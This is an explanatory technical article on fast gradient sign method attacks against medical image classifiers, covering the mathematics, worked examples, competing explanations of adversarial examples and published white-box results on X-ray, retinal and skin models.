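# Effects of one-step gradient-sign attacks on medical image classifiers

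## Medical image classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A medical image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network today, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray and outputs a label such as "pneumothorax" (air in the chest that collapses a lung) or "no finding". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image, computed to make the label wrong. The altered image is called an adversarial example and usually looks the same as the original to a person. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the oldest and fastest ways to compute such a change. It moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount in a single step. Researchers have tried it on medical classifiers since 2018, partly to simulate attacks by fraudsters or saboteurs and partly as a stress test.

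Six kinds of image recur in these studies. A chest X-ray is a grey projection of the heart, lungs and ribs, and is cheap enough to be a routine first examination. A retinal photograph, or fundus image, is a colour picture of the back of the eye. Doctors use it to look for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Dermoscopy produces a magnified, evenly lit photograph of a spot on the skin, and the usual task is to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sections of the body. A mammogram is a low-dose X-ray of the breast, used mostly for cancer screening. Histopathology images show thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope.

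### From an X-ray to a label

A chest X-ray may start as a greyscale file with 16 bits per pixel in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, as in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021). Software then shrinks it. *CheXNet* (2017), which introduced a well-known pneumonia detector, reduced each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, and many later studies use the same size. Most networks are designed for colour photographs, so the software also copies the grey image into three channels. The network's input is therefore 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, rescaled to a fixed range such as 0 to 1 or −1 to 1.

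Attack experiments typically perturb this small array. This is easier than altering the file in a hospital's archive, because a change to that file would have to survive the resizing. It also allows the three channels to differ, which tints a grey X-ray very faintly.

The network passes the array through its layers and produces one score per class. Suppose the scores are 1.2 for pneumothorax and −0.3 for no finding. The softmax function turns scores z into probabilities:

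p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In this example, the classifier gives the X-ray a probability of 0.82 for pneumothorax and 0.18 for no finding. A threshold turns the probability into a label. At the default of 0.5, the X-ray is labeled as pneumothorax. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cases might set the threshold at 0.2 and accept more false alarms. An attacker trying to hide the disease would then have to push the probability below 0.2 instead of 0.5. Because one X-ray can show several diseases, some networks have a separate output for each, with its own probability and threshold.

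Most medical teams start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet pretraining), and continue training it on medical images (fine-tuning). For example, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, took ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, replaced its top layer with new ones for the medical classes, and trained it on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, observed that nearly all the most successful published methods came from a small set of pretrained networks. They suspected that this similarity would help attackers, who could practise on a model similar to their target. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability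 Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead trained both of their networks from scratch.

### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

ℓ = −log p_y

If the X-ray above really shows a pneumothorax, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.2. If the probability of pneumothorax fell to 0.12, the loss would rise to about 2.1.

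A gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each number in a set. During training, those numbers are the network's weights. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient, and the training program slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker runs the same algorithm but holds the weights still and differentiates with respect to the image. The result has one entry for each of the 150,528 inputs. A positive entry means that brightening that pixel slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it would. For a softmax over two classes the chain rule gives the image gradient a simple form:

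∇_x ℓ = (1 − p_y) · ∇_x (z_other − z_y)

The direction that raises the loss is therefore the one that raises the wrong class's score relative to the right class's. The factor in front, 0.18 in the example, changes only the gradient's length, so it does not affect FGSM, which uses only the sign of each entry.

### Budgets and kinds of attack

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial example as an image x + δ that the model mislabels, where δ is a perturbation that keeps the image within a distance ε, called the budget, of the original x. In nearly all work on gradient-sign attacks, this distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so the budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change.

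Two papers with the same budget ε can describe attacks of different strength if they scale pixels differently. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels. If the software scales pixels from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. On a scale from −1 to 1, it is about 0.008. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a budget of 0.007 in its best-known demonstration, which was one grey level after the network's input conversion. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two levels.

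Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and uses them to compute the gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access and computes the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, in the hope that it also fools the target. Finlayson and colleagues used an independently trained surrogate with the same architecture as the target, while Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used one with a different architecture. Researchers often call transfer attacks "black-box attacks", a wider term that also covers methods that repeatedly query the target and observe its outputs.

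White-box and transfer attacks are both evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes an early taxonomy that distinguished the two and a fuller one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued later. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give a more recent edition of the institute's taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

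An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. With two classes, the attacks have the same goal because there is only one wrong label. The distinction matters when a classifier covers, for example, ten kinds of skin lesion, because mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole would have very different consequences from mistaking it for another cancer.

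### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the same share after the attacker perturbs the images. Both figures count missed diseases and false alarms together as errors. Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the model labels correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it labels correctly) separate the two.

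Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested their networks on 200 chest X-rays, 93 with disease and 107 without. One network classified 140 of the unperturbed images (70%) correctly. The researchers did not publish how many of its 60 errors were false positives and how many were false negatives. The split below is invented to fit these totals, and the attack is also invented.

| | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy |
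| --- | --- | --- |
| 93 diseased, before the attack | 62 | 31 |
| 107 healthy, before the attack | 29 | 78 |
| 93 diseased, after the attack | 20 | 73 |
| 107 healthy, after the attack | 57 | 50 |

The attack lowers sensitivity from 67% (62/93) to 22%, specificity from 73% (78/107) to 47%, and accuracy from 70% to 35%.

The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that the classifier mislabels after the attack. If a classifier labels 140 of 200 images correctly before an attack and 70 after it, and the attack corrects no earlier mistakes, the success rate is 70 of 140, or 50%. A paper could also report the same result as 65%, by counting every wrong label after the attack as a success (130 of 200), or as a 35-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

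AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a classification threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUC can reveal a weakness that accuracy hides. The classifier of Ma and colleagues had an accuracy of 94% on unaltered chest X-rays but an AUC of only 0.61. Such a gap can arise when healthy images far outnumber diseased ones, because a model that labelled every image healthy would usually be right but would find no disease. An attack that reduces such a model's accuracy to zero therefore destroys less diagnostic ability than the original 94% suggests.

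Adversarial attacks can reduce a classifier's AUC to well below chance. Projected gradient descent, a repeated form of the gradient-sign step, reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier from 94.9% to zero and its AUC from 0.937 to zero. An AUC of zero means that every attacked diseased image scored below every attacked healthy one. Random damage would not reverse the ranking like this, but the attack does because it uses each image's correct label to push the score in the wrong direction.

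### Origins

Attempts to fool classifiers are older than deep learning. Finlayson and colleagues cite spammers, who evaded filters by adding innocent words or changing spellings. The modern subject begins with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and barely visible changes made an image-recognition network label a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with different setups or training data.

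Random noise was far less harmful than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. The network classified none correctly when the perturbations were designed for it, even though they were around a sixteenth of the size of the noise.

Their search was slow because it solved an optimisation problem for each image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single gradient computation, which they called the fast gradient sign method. Speed was a major aim because it made it practical to train models on attacked images with their correct labels, a technique known as adversarial training.

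Medical studies followed in 2018. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, applied FGSM and other attacks to skin-lesion classifiers and believed their work was the first of its kind in medical imaging. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also counts it among the first. They used the attacked images as a harder test than a normal test set, while granting that such images may never occur in naturally acquired data. In the same month, Finlayson and colleagues considered fraud, describing how a doctor might alter an image to justify a procedure or an insurer might alter one to refuse it. They attacked classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images with projected gradient descent. In July, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested FGSM and nine other attacks on chest X-rays.

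Ma and colleagues report that Paschali and colleagues reduced accuracy from above 87% to almost 0%, but those numbers match the results of Finlayson and colleagues. Paschali's group measured much smaller drops. More recent work includes *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) on the medical side and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) on the theoretical side.

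### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a tiny change to every pixel adds up to a large change in a classifier's score, but the size of that change for a particular medical network has to be measured by experiment.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) treats white-box experiments as a worst-case evaluation because they give the attacker every advantage. FGSM, however, may miss the worst case even in a white-box setting. If a single step brings accuracy close to zero, the model is fragile at that perturbation budget. If accuracy stays high, a better attack may still find a damaging perturbation within the same budget, so claims of robustness need tests with stronger attacks. Comparisons between architectures have the same limitation, and they also need the same images and budget before a difference in accuracy under attack can be attributed to the models.

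Transfer experiments more closely approximate an attack by an outsider who has no access to the model's weights, though their results depend on how much the surrogate resembles the target. None of these experiments measures whether a radiologist would notice the altered image or overrule the wrong label, which researchers have to test with clinicians. Incident records could show whether anyone attacks working systems, but an empty record is hard to interpret because clinicians would not report a perturbation too faint to see.

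## Theory: how the perturbation is computed and why one step can suffice

Finding the most damaging perturbation within a budget ε means searching over 150,528 numbers at once, and there is no formula for the answer in a deep network. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, for which there is a formula.

### Deriving the formula

Write g for the image gradient ∇_x ℓ. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

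ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss near the image as a plane with a constant slope. The budget allows each δ_i to take any value from −ε to ε, whatever happens at the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The solution is

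δ = ε · sign(∇_x ℓ)

and the attacked image is x + δ. Each pixel adds ε|g_i| to the loss, so the predicted total rise is

ε Σ_i |g_i|

The formula changes a pixel by the full ε even if its gradient is almost zero, because changing one pixel does not limit how much another can change. Only a pixel with a gradient of exactly zero stays the same. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the same rise in loss as part of a general rule for different kinds of perturbation budget. The sum of absolute gradients is therefore a rough measure of how fragile a model is at a particular image.

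Ali, Basha and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles*, list the steps of the computation for brain scans with pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

1. Run the image through the network (the forward pass).
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss from the output and the label.
3. Run backpropagation all the way to the image (the backward pass).
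4. Keep only the sign of each entry.
5. Add ε times that sign to each pixel.
6. Clip values below 0 up to 0 and values above 1 down to 1.

Computing the perturbation takes about as much work as one training step on one image. One of the formulas in Ali and colleagues' paper uses the sign of the loss instead of the sign of its gradient, although their program listing is correct. Anyone who copied that formula would brighten the whole scan by ε, because cross-entropy is never negative.

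Clipping matters for X-rays because they often have large black areas. A pixel at 0 cannot get darker, so if its gradient is negative, clipping cancels its change. The loss then rises by less than ε Σ|g_i|.

### A four-pixel example

A logistic classifier for a four-pixel image computes a score s = w · x + b and converts it to a probability of disease, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3), b = −0.1 and x = (0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.20), and suppose the patient has the disease. The score is 0.35 and the probability is 0.59, so the classifier is correct at a threshold of 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −(1 − p)w. With ε = 0.06, FGSM changes the pixels as follows.

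| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Loss gradient | Change | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.83 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | +0.06 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.20 | 1.24 | +0.06 | 0.26 |

The score falls by 0.06 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 3) = 0.39, to −0.04. The probability falls to 0.49 and the classifier misses the disease. The linear formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.16, but it rises by 0.18 because the cross-entropy curves slightly upwards.

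The score is a linear function of the pixels, so no other perturbation within this budget could lower it further. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call FGSM exact for logistic regression. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

On four pixels the attack needs a change of about 15 grey levels out of 255, which might be visible. A full-sized image has 150,528 inputs, so with a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to about 1,505. The same fall of 0.39 in the score then requires an ε of only 0.00026, or about 0.07 of a grey level. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general formula for the change in score as εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs. The comparison assumes that the starting score stays at 0.35 as the image grows,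 which matters in the dispute over what causes adversarial examples.

### Why random noise does so little

Suppose a scanner adds or subtracts ε at each pixel, independently and with equal probability. To first order, the expected change in the loss is zero because the positive and negative terms tend to cancel, and the standard deviation of the change is ε√(Σ g_i²). The attack instead increases the loss by ε Σ|g_i|. If all the gradient entries have the same magnitude, this increase is √n times the standard deviation for the noise, or about 388 times for n = 150,528.

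Of the 16 possible sign combinations in the four-pixel example, only the one FGSM picks changes the label. Even reversing the sign for the least important pixel would leave the score at 0.02. In the full-sized example, noise would need an amplitude of about 26 grey levels to shift the score as much as an attack of 0.07 grey levels.

The factor of 388 is an upper limit. It falls to about 310 if the gradient entries follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and to about 39 if only 1% of the inputs have any influence. Even then, scanner noise is not equivalent to an attack of the same amplitude, so a classifier that tolerates noisy scans may still fail under FGSM.

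Training on random noise does not help much against FGSM either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, ran a similar control on ImageNet with Inception v3, an image-recognition network. Under FGSM at a budget of two grey levels, their noise-trained network classified 38.8% of images correctly, slightly less than the 40.7% for a network trained without noise.

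### Which label the attacker uses

The loss depends on a label. The original method uses the true label, but an attacker could instead use the label the model predicts for the unaltered image. The two attacks are identical if the model classifies that image correctly. If the model already gets it wrong, using the true label pushes the image further into the wrong class, while using the predicted label pushes it away from that class, which in a two-class task means towards the right one.

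Whether an attack uses true or predicted labels can greatly change the reported accuracy. Suppose a two-class model labels 140 of 200 X-rays correctly, as one of the networks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did, and the attack is strong enough to change any prediction it targets. With true labels, all 200 images end up wrong, so accuracy under attack is zero. With predicted labels, the attack also corrects the 60 original mistakes, so accuracy is 30%. The attack success rate is 100% in both cases because it counts only the 140 images that the model originally labeled correctly.

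True labels cause a different problem when a model has been adversarially trained. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. It then correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the perturbation budget. They named this higher accuracy on attacked images label leaking. They argue that a single step with the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the change and use it to predict the label.

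They confirmed this by training and testing another copy with a one-step attack that did not use the true label. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% under attack, so the odd improvement disappeared. They advise using the predicted label instead of the true one when testing robustness with FGSM. They also found label leaking in the adversarially trained digit classifier from the original FGSM paper, but it affected only 79 in 10,000 images at the worst budget, too few for anyone to have noticed.

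Using predicted labels may not fully prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks whose training attacks never used true labels, and attributes it to one-step adversarial training in general. After such training, a small step along the gradient sign sometimes lowers the loss. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that starting the step from a random point within the perturbation budget prevents label leaking during training. However, the same random start weakens a one-step attack used for testing.

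Label leaking is a concern when researchers train a classifier on FGSM images, test it on FGSM images generated using the true labels, and report that accuracy has recovered. It is not a concern for a medical classifier with no adversarial training.

### Targeted, Euclidean and multi-label versions

A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label t instead of raising it for the right one:

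x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇_x ℓ(x, t))

With two classes this gives the same perturbation as before, but with more classes the results differ. Kurakin and colleagues often targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. On their undefended network this caused errors on 69% to 73% of images, compared with 63% to 69% for plain FGSM. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* describes the least-likely-class target as weak and recommends a different one, so the strength of this target seems to depend on the model and the task.

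The L2 version limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of the largest change to any pixel. The best step for a linear loss is then proportional to the gradient:

x_adv = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

An L2 step puts most of the change where the gradient is largest. In the four-pixel example, the FGSM perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.12. An L2 step of that length lowers the score by 0.45 instead of 0.39, but it changes the fourth pixel by 0.095, well over the original limit of 0.06. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on how one measures the perturbation's size. An L2 budget of 0.06 spread evenly over 150,528 inputs would change each by only 0.04 grey levels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues convert a per-pixel budget to an L2 budget by multiplying it by √n, where n is the number of inputs.

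When a chest X-ray classifier has a separate output for each disease, its loss combines all of them. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a typical classifier with 14 outputs, whose loss is the average of 14 binary cross-entropies with extra weight on diseases that are present. The weight is 8 for 12 of the 14 diseases, to make up for their rarity. The image gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the 14 scores. Each score's gradient enters with the factor p_c, the disease's predicted probability, if the disease is absent, and −v_c(1 − p_c) if it is present, where v_c is the disease's extra weight.

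Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.82 to a disease that is present in an X-ray and 0.3 to one that is absent. With v_c = 8, the factors have sizes 1.44 and 0.3, so if the two scores respond about equally to the pixels, the FGSM perturbation is directed mostly at hiding the real disease. Without the extra weight, the factors are 0.18 and 0.3, and the perturbation is directed more at adding a false finding. An experiment can therefore produce mainly missed diseases or false alarms, depending on whether the attack reuses the training weights. An attacker who wants to hide one disease should leave the other 13 out of the loss.

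The same classifier averages its probabilities over the X-ray and its mirror image. A white-box attacker has to differentiate that average, because a perturbation computed from the unmirrored pass alone doesn't account for the mirrored pass, which contributes half of the prediction.

### Pixel scales and rounding

Inputs to models pretrained on ImageNet are usually normalised after the pixels are scaled to between 0 and 1. Normalisation subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, both taken from ImageNet. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), which attacked a classifier of COVID-19 X-rays, lists the standard deviations as 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue. Dividing by about 0.225 stretches the scale more than fourfold, so a given ε covers fewer grey levels on the normalised scale than on the 0-to-1 scale.

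| Scale on which the program adds ε | ε = 1/255, in grey levels | ε = 0.021, in grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 5.4 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| After ImageNet normalisation | 0.2 | 1.2 |

An ε of 0.021 could mean five grey levels or barely more than one, depending on the scale. Kurakin and colleagues always state ε on the 0-to-255 scale. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report some of their settings in normalised units and tell readers to multiply by 0.2 to convert them to the 0-to-1 scale.

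The clipping range must also match the scale. After normalisation, valid values in the red channel run from about −2.1 to 2.2. Clipping them to 0–1 would turn all red values below 0.485 on the original scale into one shade and all those above 0.714 into another. The classifier might well fail on such an image, but mostly because of the clipping rather than the perturbation.

Very small perturbations may be lost when the image is saved. An 8-bit file stores whole grey levels, so if the attack moves a pixel from level 120 to 120.3, the file will contain 120. Changes below half a grey level disappear, including the 0.07-level attack in the worked example. A budget of 1/255 on the −1 to 1 scale is exactly half a level, so whether the change is kept depends on the rounding rule. This problem does not arise in experiments that pass the perturbed array to the network in memory.

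Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than one grey level in an 8-bit image, since the sensor or the file format discards them anyway. Hospital files can be more precise. The X-rays from the outside hospital data in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* had 10 to 16 bits per pixel, and a 12-bit file can record differences of a sixteenth of an 8-bit grey level. But the software in that study converted the X-rays to 8 bits before resizing them, so most perturbations that fine would be lost before the network received the image.

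### When the straight line is wrong

The derivation uses the gradient at the original image and assumes that it stays constant up to the maximum allowed perturbation. This is approximately true of many networks because they consist largely of linear operations and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the scores are exactly linear in the pixels. A larger perturbation switches more units, which changes the gradient.

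*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on the resulting error for a step along the gradient itself. If the gradient changes by no more than 10% of its length anywhere within reach of the step, a step meant to lower the score by 1 will lower it by between 0.9 and 1.1. If the gradient can change by more than 100%, the bound no longer guarantees that the score falls.

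FGSM can also overshoot. If a model misses the disease when an X-ray's pixels shift by two grey levels in the attack direction but detects it again after six, an attack with ε = 2 succeeds and one with ε = 8 fails. The true worst case can never get milder as ε grows, because a larger ε still allows every smaller perturbation. If accuracy under FGSM rises with ε, the attack is therefore missing perturbations that fool the model.

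Results on photographs suggest that the loss can curve over the length of a single step. On Kurakin and colleagues' undefended network, the FGSM error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for every perturbation size from 2 to 32 grey levels, although a linear loss would rise sixteen times as much at 32 as at 2. Taking repeated small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one raised the error rate above 99%. Curvature may also matter for medical models, since Ma and colleagues attribute part of their fragility to a sharp loss surface. In models with gradient masking, gradients can be misleading even very close to the original image.

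### Is linearity the cause of adversarial examples?

Before FGSM, the leading guess was that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too irregular. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples might lie in tiny pockets near every normal image, much as there are rational numbers near every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are too linear. In their account, engineers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, and a linear function of many inputs can add up many tiny input changes into a large change in the output.

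Their main evidence was that a single step based on a linear approximation fooled every ordinary network they tried, whereas it should fail against a very irregular function. They also traced a network's ten scores as they moved one handwritten digit along the FGSM direction. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε instead of appearing in pockets.

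Later proofs show that one step can suffice for simple networks. Bubeck and colleagues studied two-layer networks with random weights, scaled so that an image with n inputs has length √n. With high probability, the score and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n. A step of length about 1 therefore changes the sign of the score. For 150,528 inputs, that step is about 1/388 of the image's length. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider class of activation functions. These proofs concern untrained networks and a step along the gradient instead of its sign. They therefore explain why a one-step attack can work, but they don't prove that it must work on a trained X-ray classifier.

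Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation. They point out that if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the classifier's score also grows with the number of inputs. The attack's effect relative to the score then stays constant, so the number of inputs alone can't explain why the classifier is vulnerable. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each set. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of images took roughly the same change per pixel at both sizes, even though the larger images had about 50 times as many pixels.

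They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave weight only to the right half. Moving a black image along the gradient turned its right half grey and then white, so the classifier changed its answer when a person would.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a different effect of size when they enlarged small colour photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not change, but the networks became easier to fool, and the sum of absolute gradients grew in proportion to √n, where n is the number of inputs. They argue that Goodfellow and colleagues overestimated this growth by ignoring that programmers give layers with more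 inputs smaller starting weights, typically in proportion to 1/√n. The sum of n changes, each scaled by 1/√n, grows as √n.

The two experiments are compatible. As the number of pixels n grows, a model's sensitivity to a fixed change per pixel stays constant if its average gradient entry shrinks as fast as 1/n. Tanay and Griffin's simple classifier behaved this way because it could spread the same decision over more pixels. The convolutional networks' gradients shrank only as 1/√n, unless the researchers added strong regularisation, which penalises large gradients. Linearity therefore explains why one step is enough to exploit a large gradient, but not why the gradient is large.

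How much of a network's vulnerability the linear account explains depends on the perturbation budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was, even to repeated attacks. They used a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range in that experiment, a little over one grey level, and 0.08% in the experiment on image size. Their results therefore support the linear account well at around one grey level but only weakly at eight or sixteen. Their proofs do not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, which many medical studies use, although the researchers expect the same principles to apply.

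There are several rival explanations for the large gradients. Tanay and Griffin note that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's decision boundary can tilt along a direction in which images hardly vary without changing many of its answers. In one of their calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, and turning the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle relabels only 0.2% of the images. But the tilted boundary passes very close to all the images, so a small push in the low-variance direction moves them across it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting and found that stronger regularisation helped. Their account is compatible with one-step attacks because a tilted boundary can still be flat.

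*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns. The paper also argues that linearity is not a full explanation, because some adversarial examples violate the linear approximation and less linear classifiers are no more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had one apparent counterexample to the claim about less linear classifiers, a network of radial basis functions, which respond only to images close to a stored pattern. FGSM still fooled it on 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. They conceded that such networks do not generalise well, so the result is weak evidence about the models that hospitals would use.

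A newer proposal links adversarial examples to superposition, which *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) defines as a state in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features must then share directions, so activating one partly activates others, and an attacker may be able to exploit this interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image network, they showed only that making the network more robust affected superposition, which does not establish that superposition made it fragile.

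*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop easily erased patterns, which leaves fewer features to store. In a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which patterns were easily erased, the network dropped exactly those. Nobody has such a list for chest X-rays or retinal photographs, so the explanation is much harder to check there.

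## White-box experiments: how far accuracy falls

Researchers measure how far a particular X-ray or retinal classifier's accuracy falls by using the trained model's weights to attack it, since none of these explanations predicts the drop. The usual reference point is the experiment that Ma and colleagues first published in 2019, which applied one network and one attack procedure to three medical tasks.

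### One network, three tasks

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a separate ResNet-50 for each task. The retinal model detected diabetic retinopathy of moderate or worse severity, the chest X-ray model separated pneumothorax from "no finding", and the skin model separated malignant from benign lesions. Two more X-ray models covered additional classes, one adding "mass" and the other adding both "mass" and "nodule". After training, the researchers froze the weights and used the true labels to compute FGSM perturbations for the test images.

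| Images | Classes | Test images | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.3/255 | FGSM, ε = 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal photographs | 2 | 10,644 | 91.03% | – | 1.15% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 8,383 | 93.99% | 16.26% | 1.90% |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 9,980 | 90.01% | 10.07% | 2.14% |
| Chest X-rays | 4 | 10,396 | 84.26% | 3.01% | 0.74% |
| Skin images | 2 | 533 | 87.62% | – | 29.98% |

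The researchers tabulated results for the smaller budget, ε = 0.3/255, only for X-rays. They scaled pixels from −1 to 1, so if ε applies to that scale, 1/255 is half a grey level and 0.3/255 is about a seventh of one. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round away the smaller change, so the X-ray results at 0.3/255 show how sensitive the network is rather than what an attacker could achieve with a saved image.

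The skin model held up best against the single-step attack. With 533 test images, the sampling error is about four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between this task and the other two. The skin model also had the fewest training images (18,438, against 53,219 for the two-class X-ray model and 75,397 for the retinal one), but the experiment does not show whether this mattered. Attacks that repeat the step brought the skin model's accuracy below 1% at the same budget, so it was not robust.

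Adding classes made the X-ray models easier to fool at 0.3/255. Their lower clean accuracy explains little of this, since accuracy under attack still fell from 17% to 11% to 4% of clean accuracy as classes were added. Each added class gives an untargeted attack another way to succeed. At 1/255, accuracy was slightly higher with three classes (2.14%) than with two (1.90%), but each figure comes from a single trained network, so a difference that small could be chance.

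### What the AUC figures mean

At 1/255, FGSM lowered AUC from 81.91% to 3.71% for the retinal model, from 61.25% to 0.96% for the two-class X-ray model and from 78.74% to 20.58% for the skin model. As in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment, the attack pushes scores away from the true labels, reversing the ranking, so all three results are far below the 50% of random guessing.

The X-ray model's low AUC before any attack has a different cause. Researchers normally calculate AUC from a model's probabilities. If they calculate it from the final labels instead, counting ties as half, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity at the threshold used to assign those labels.

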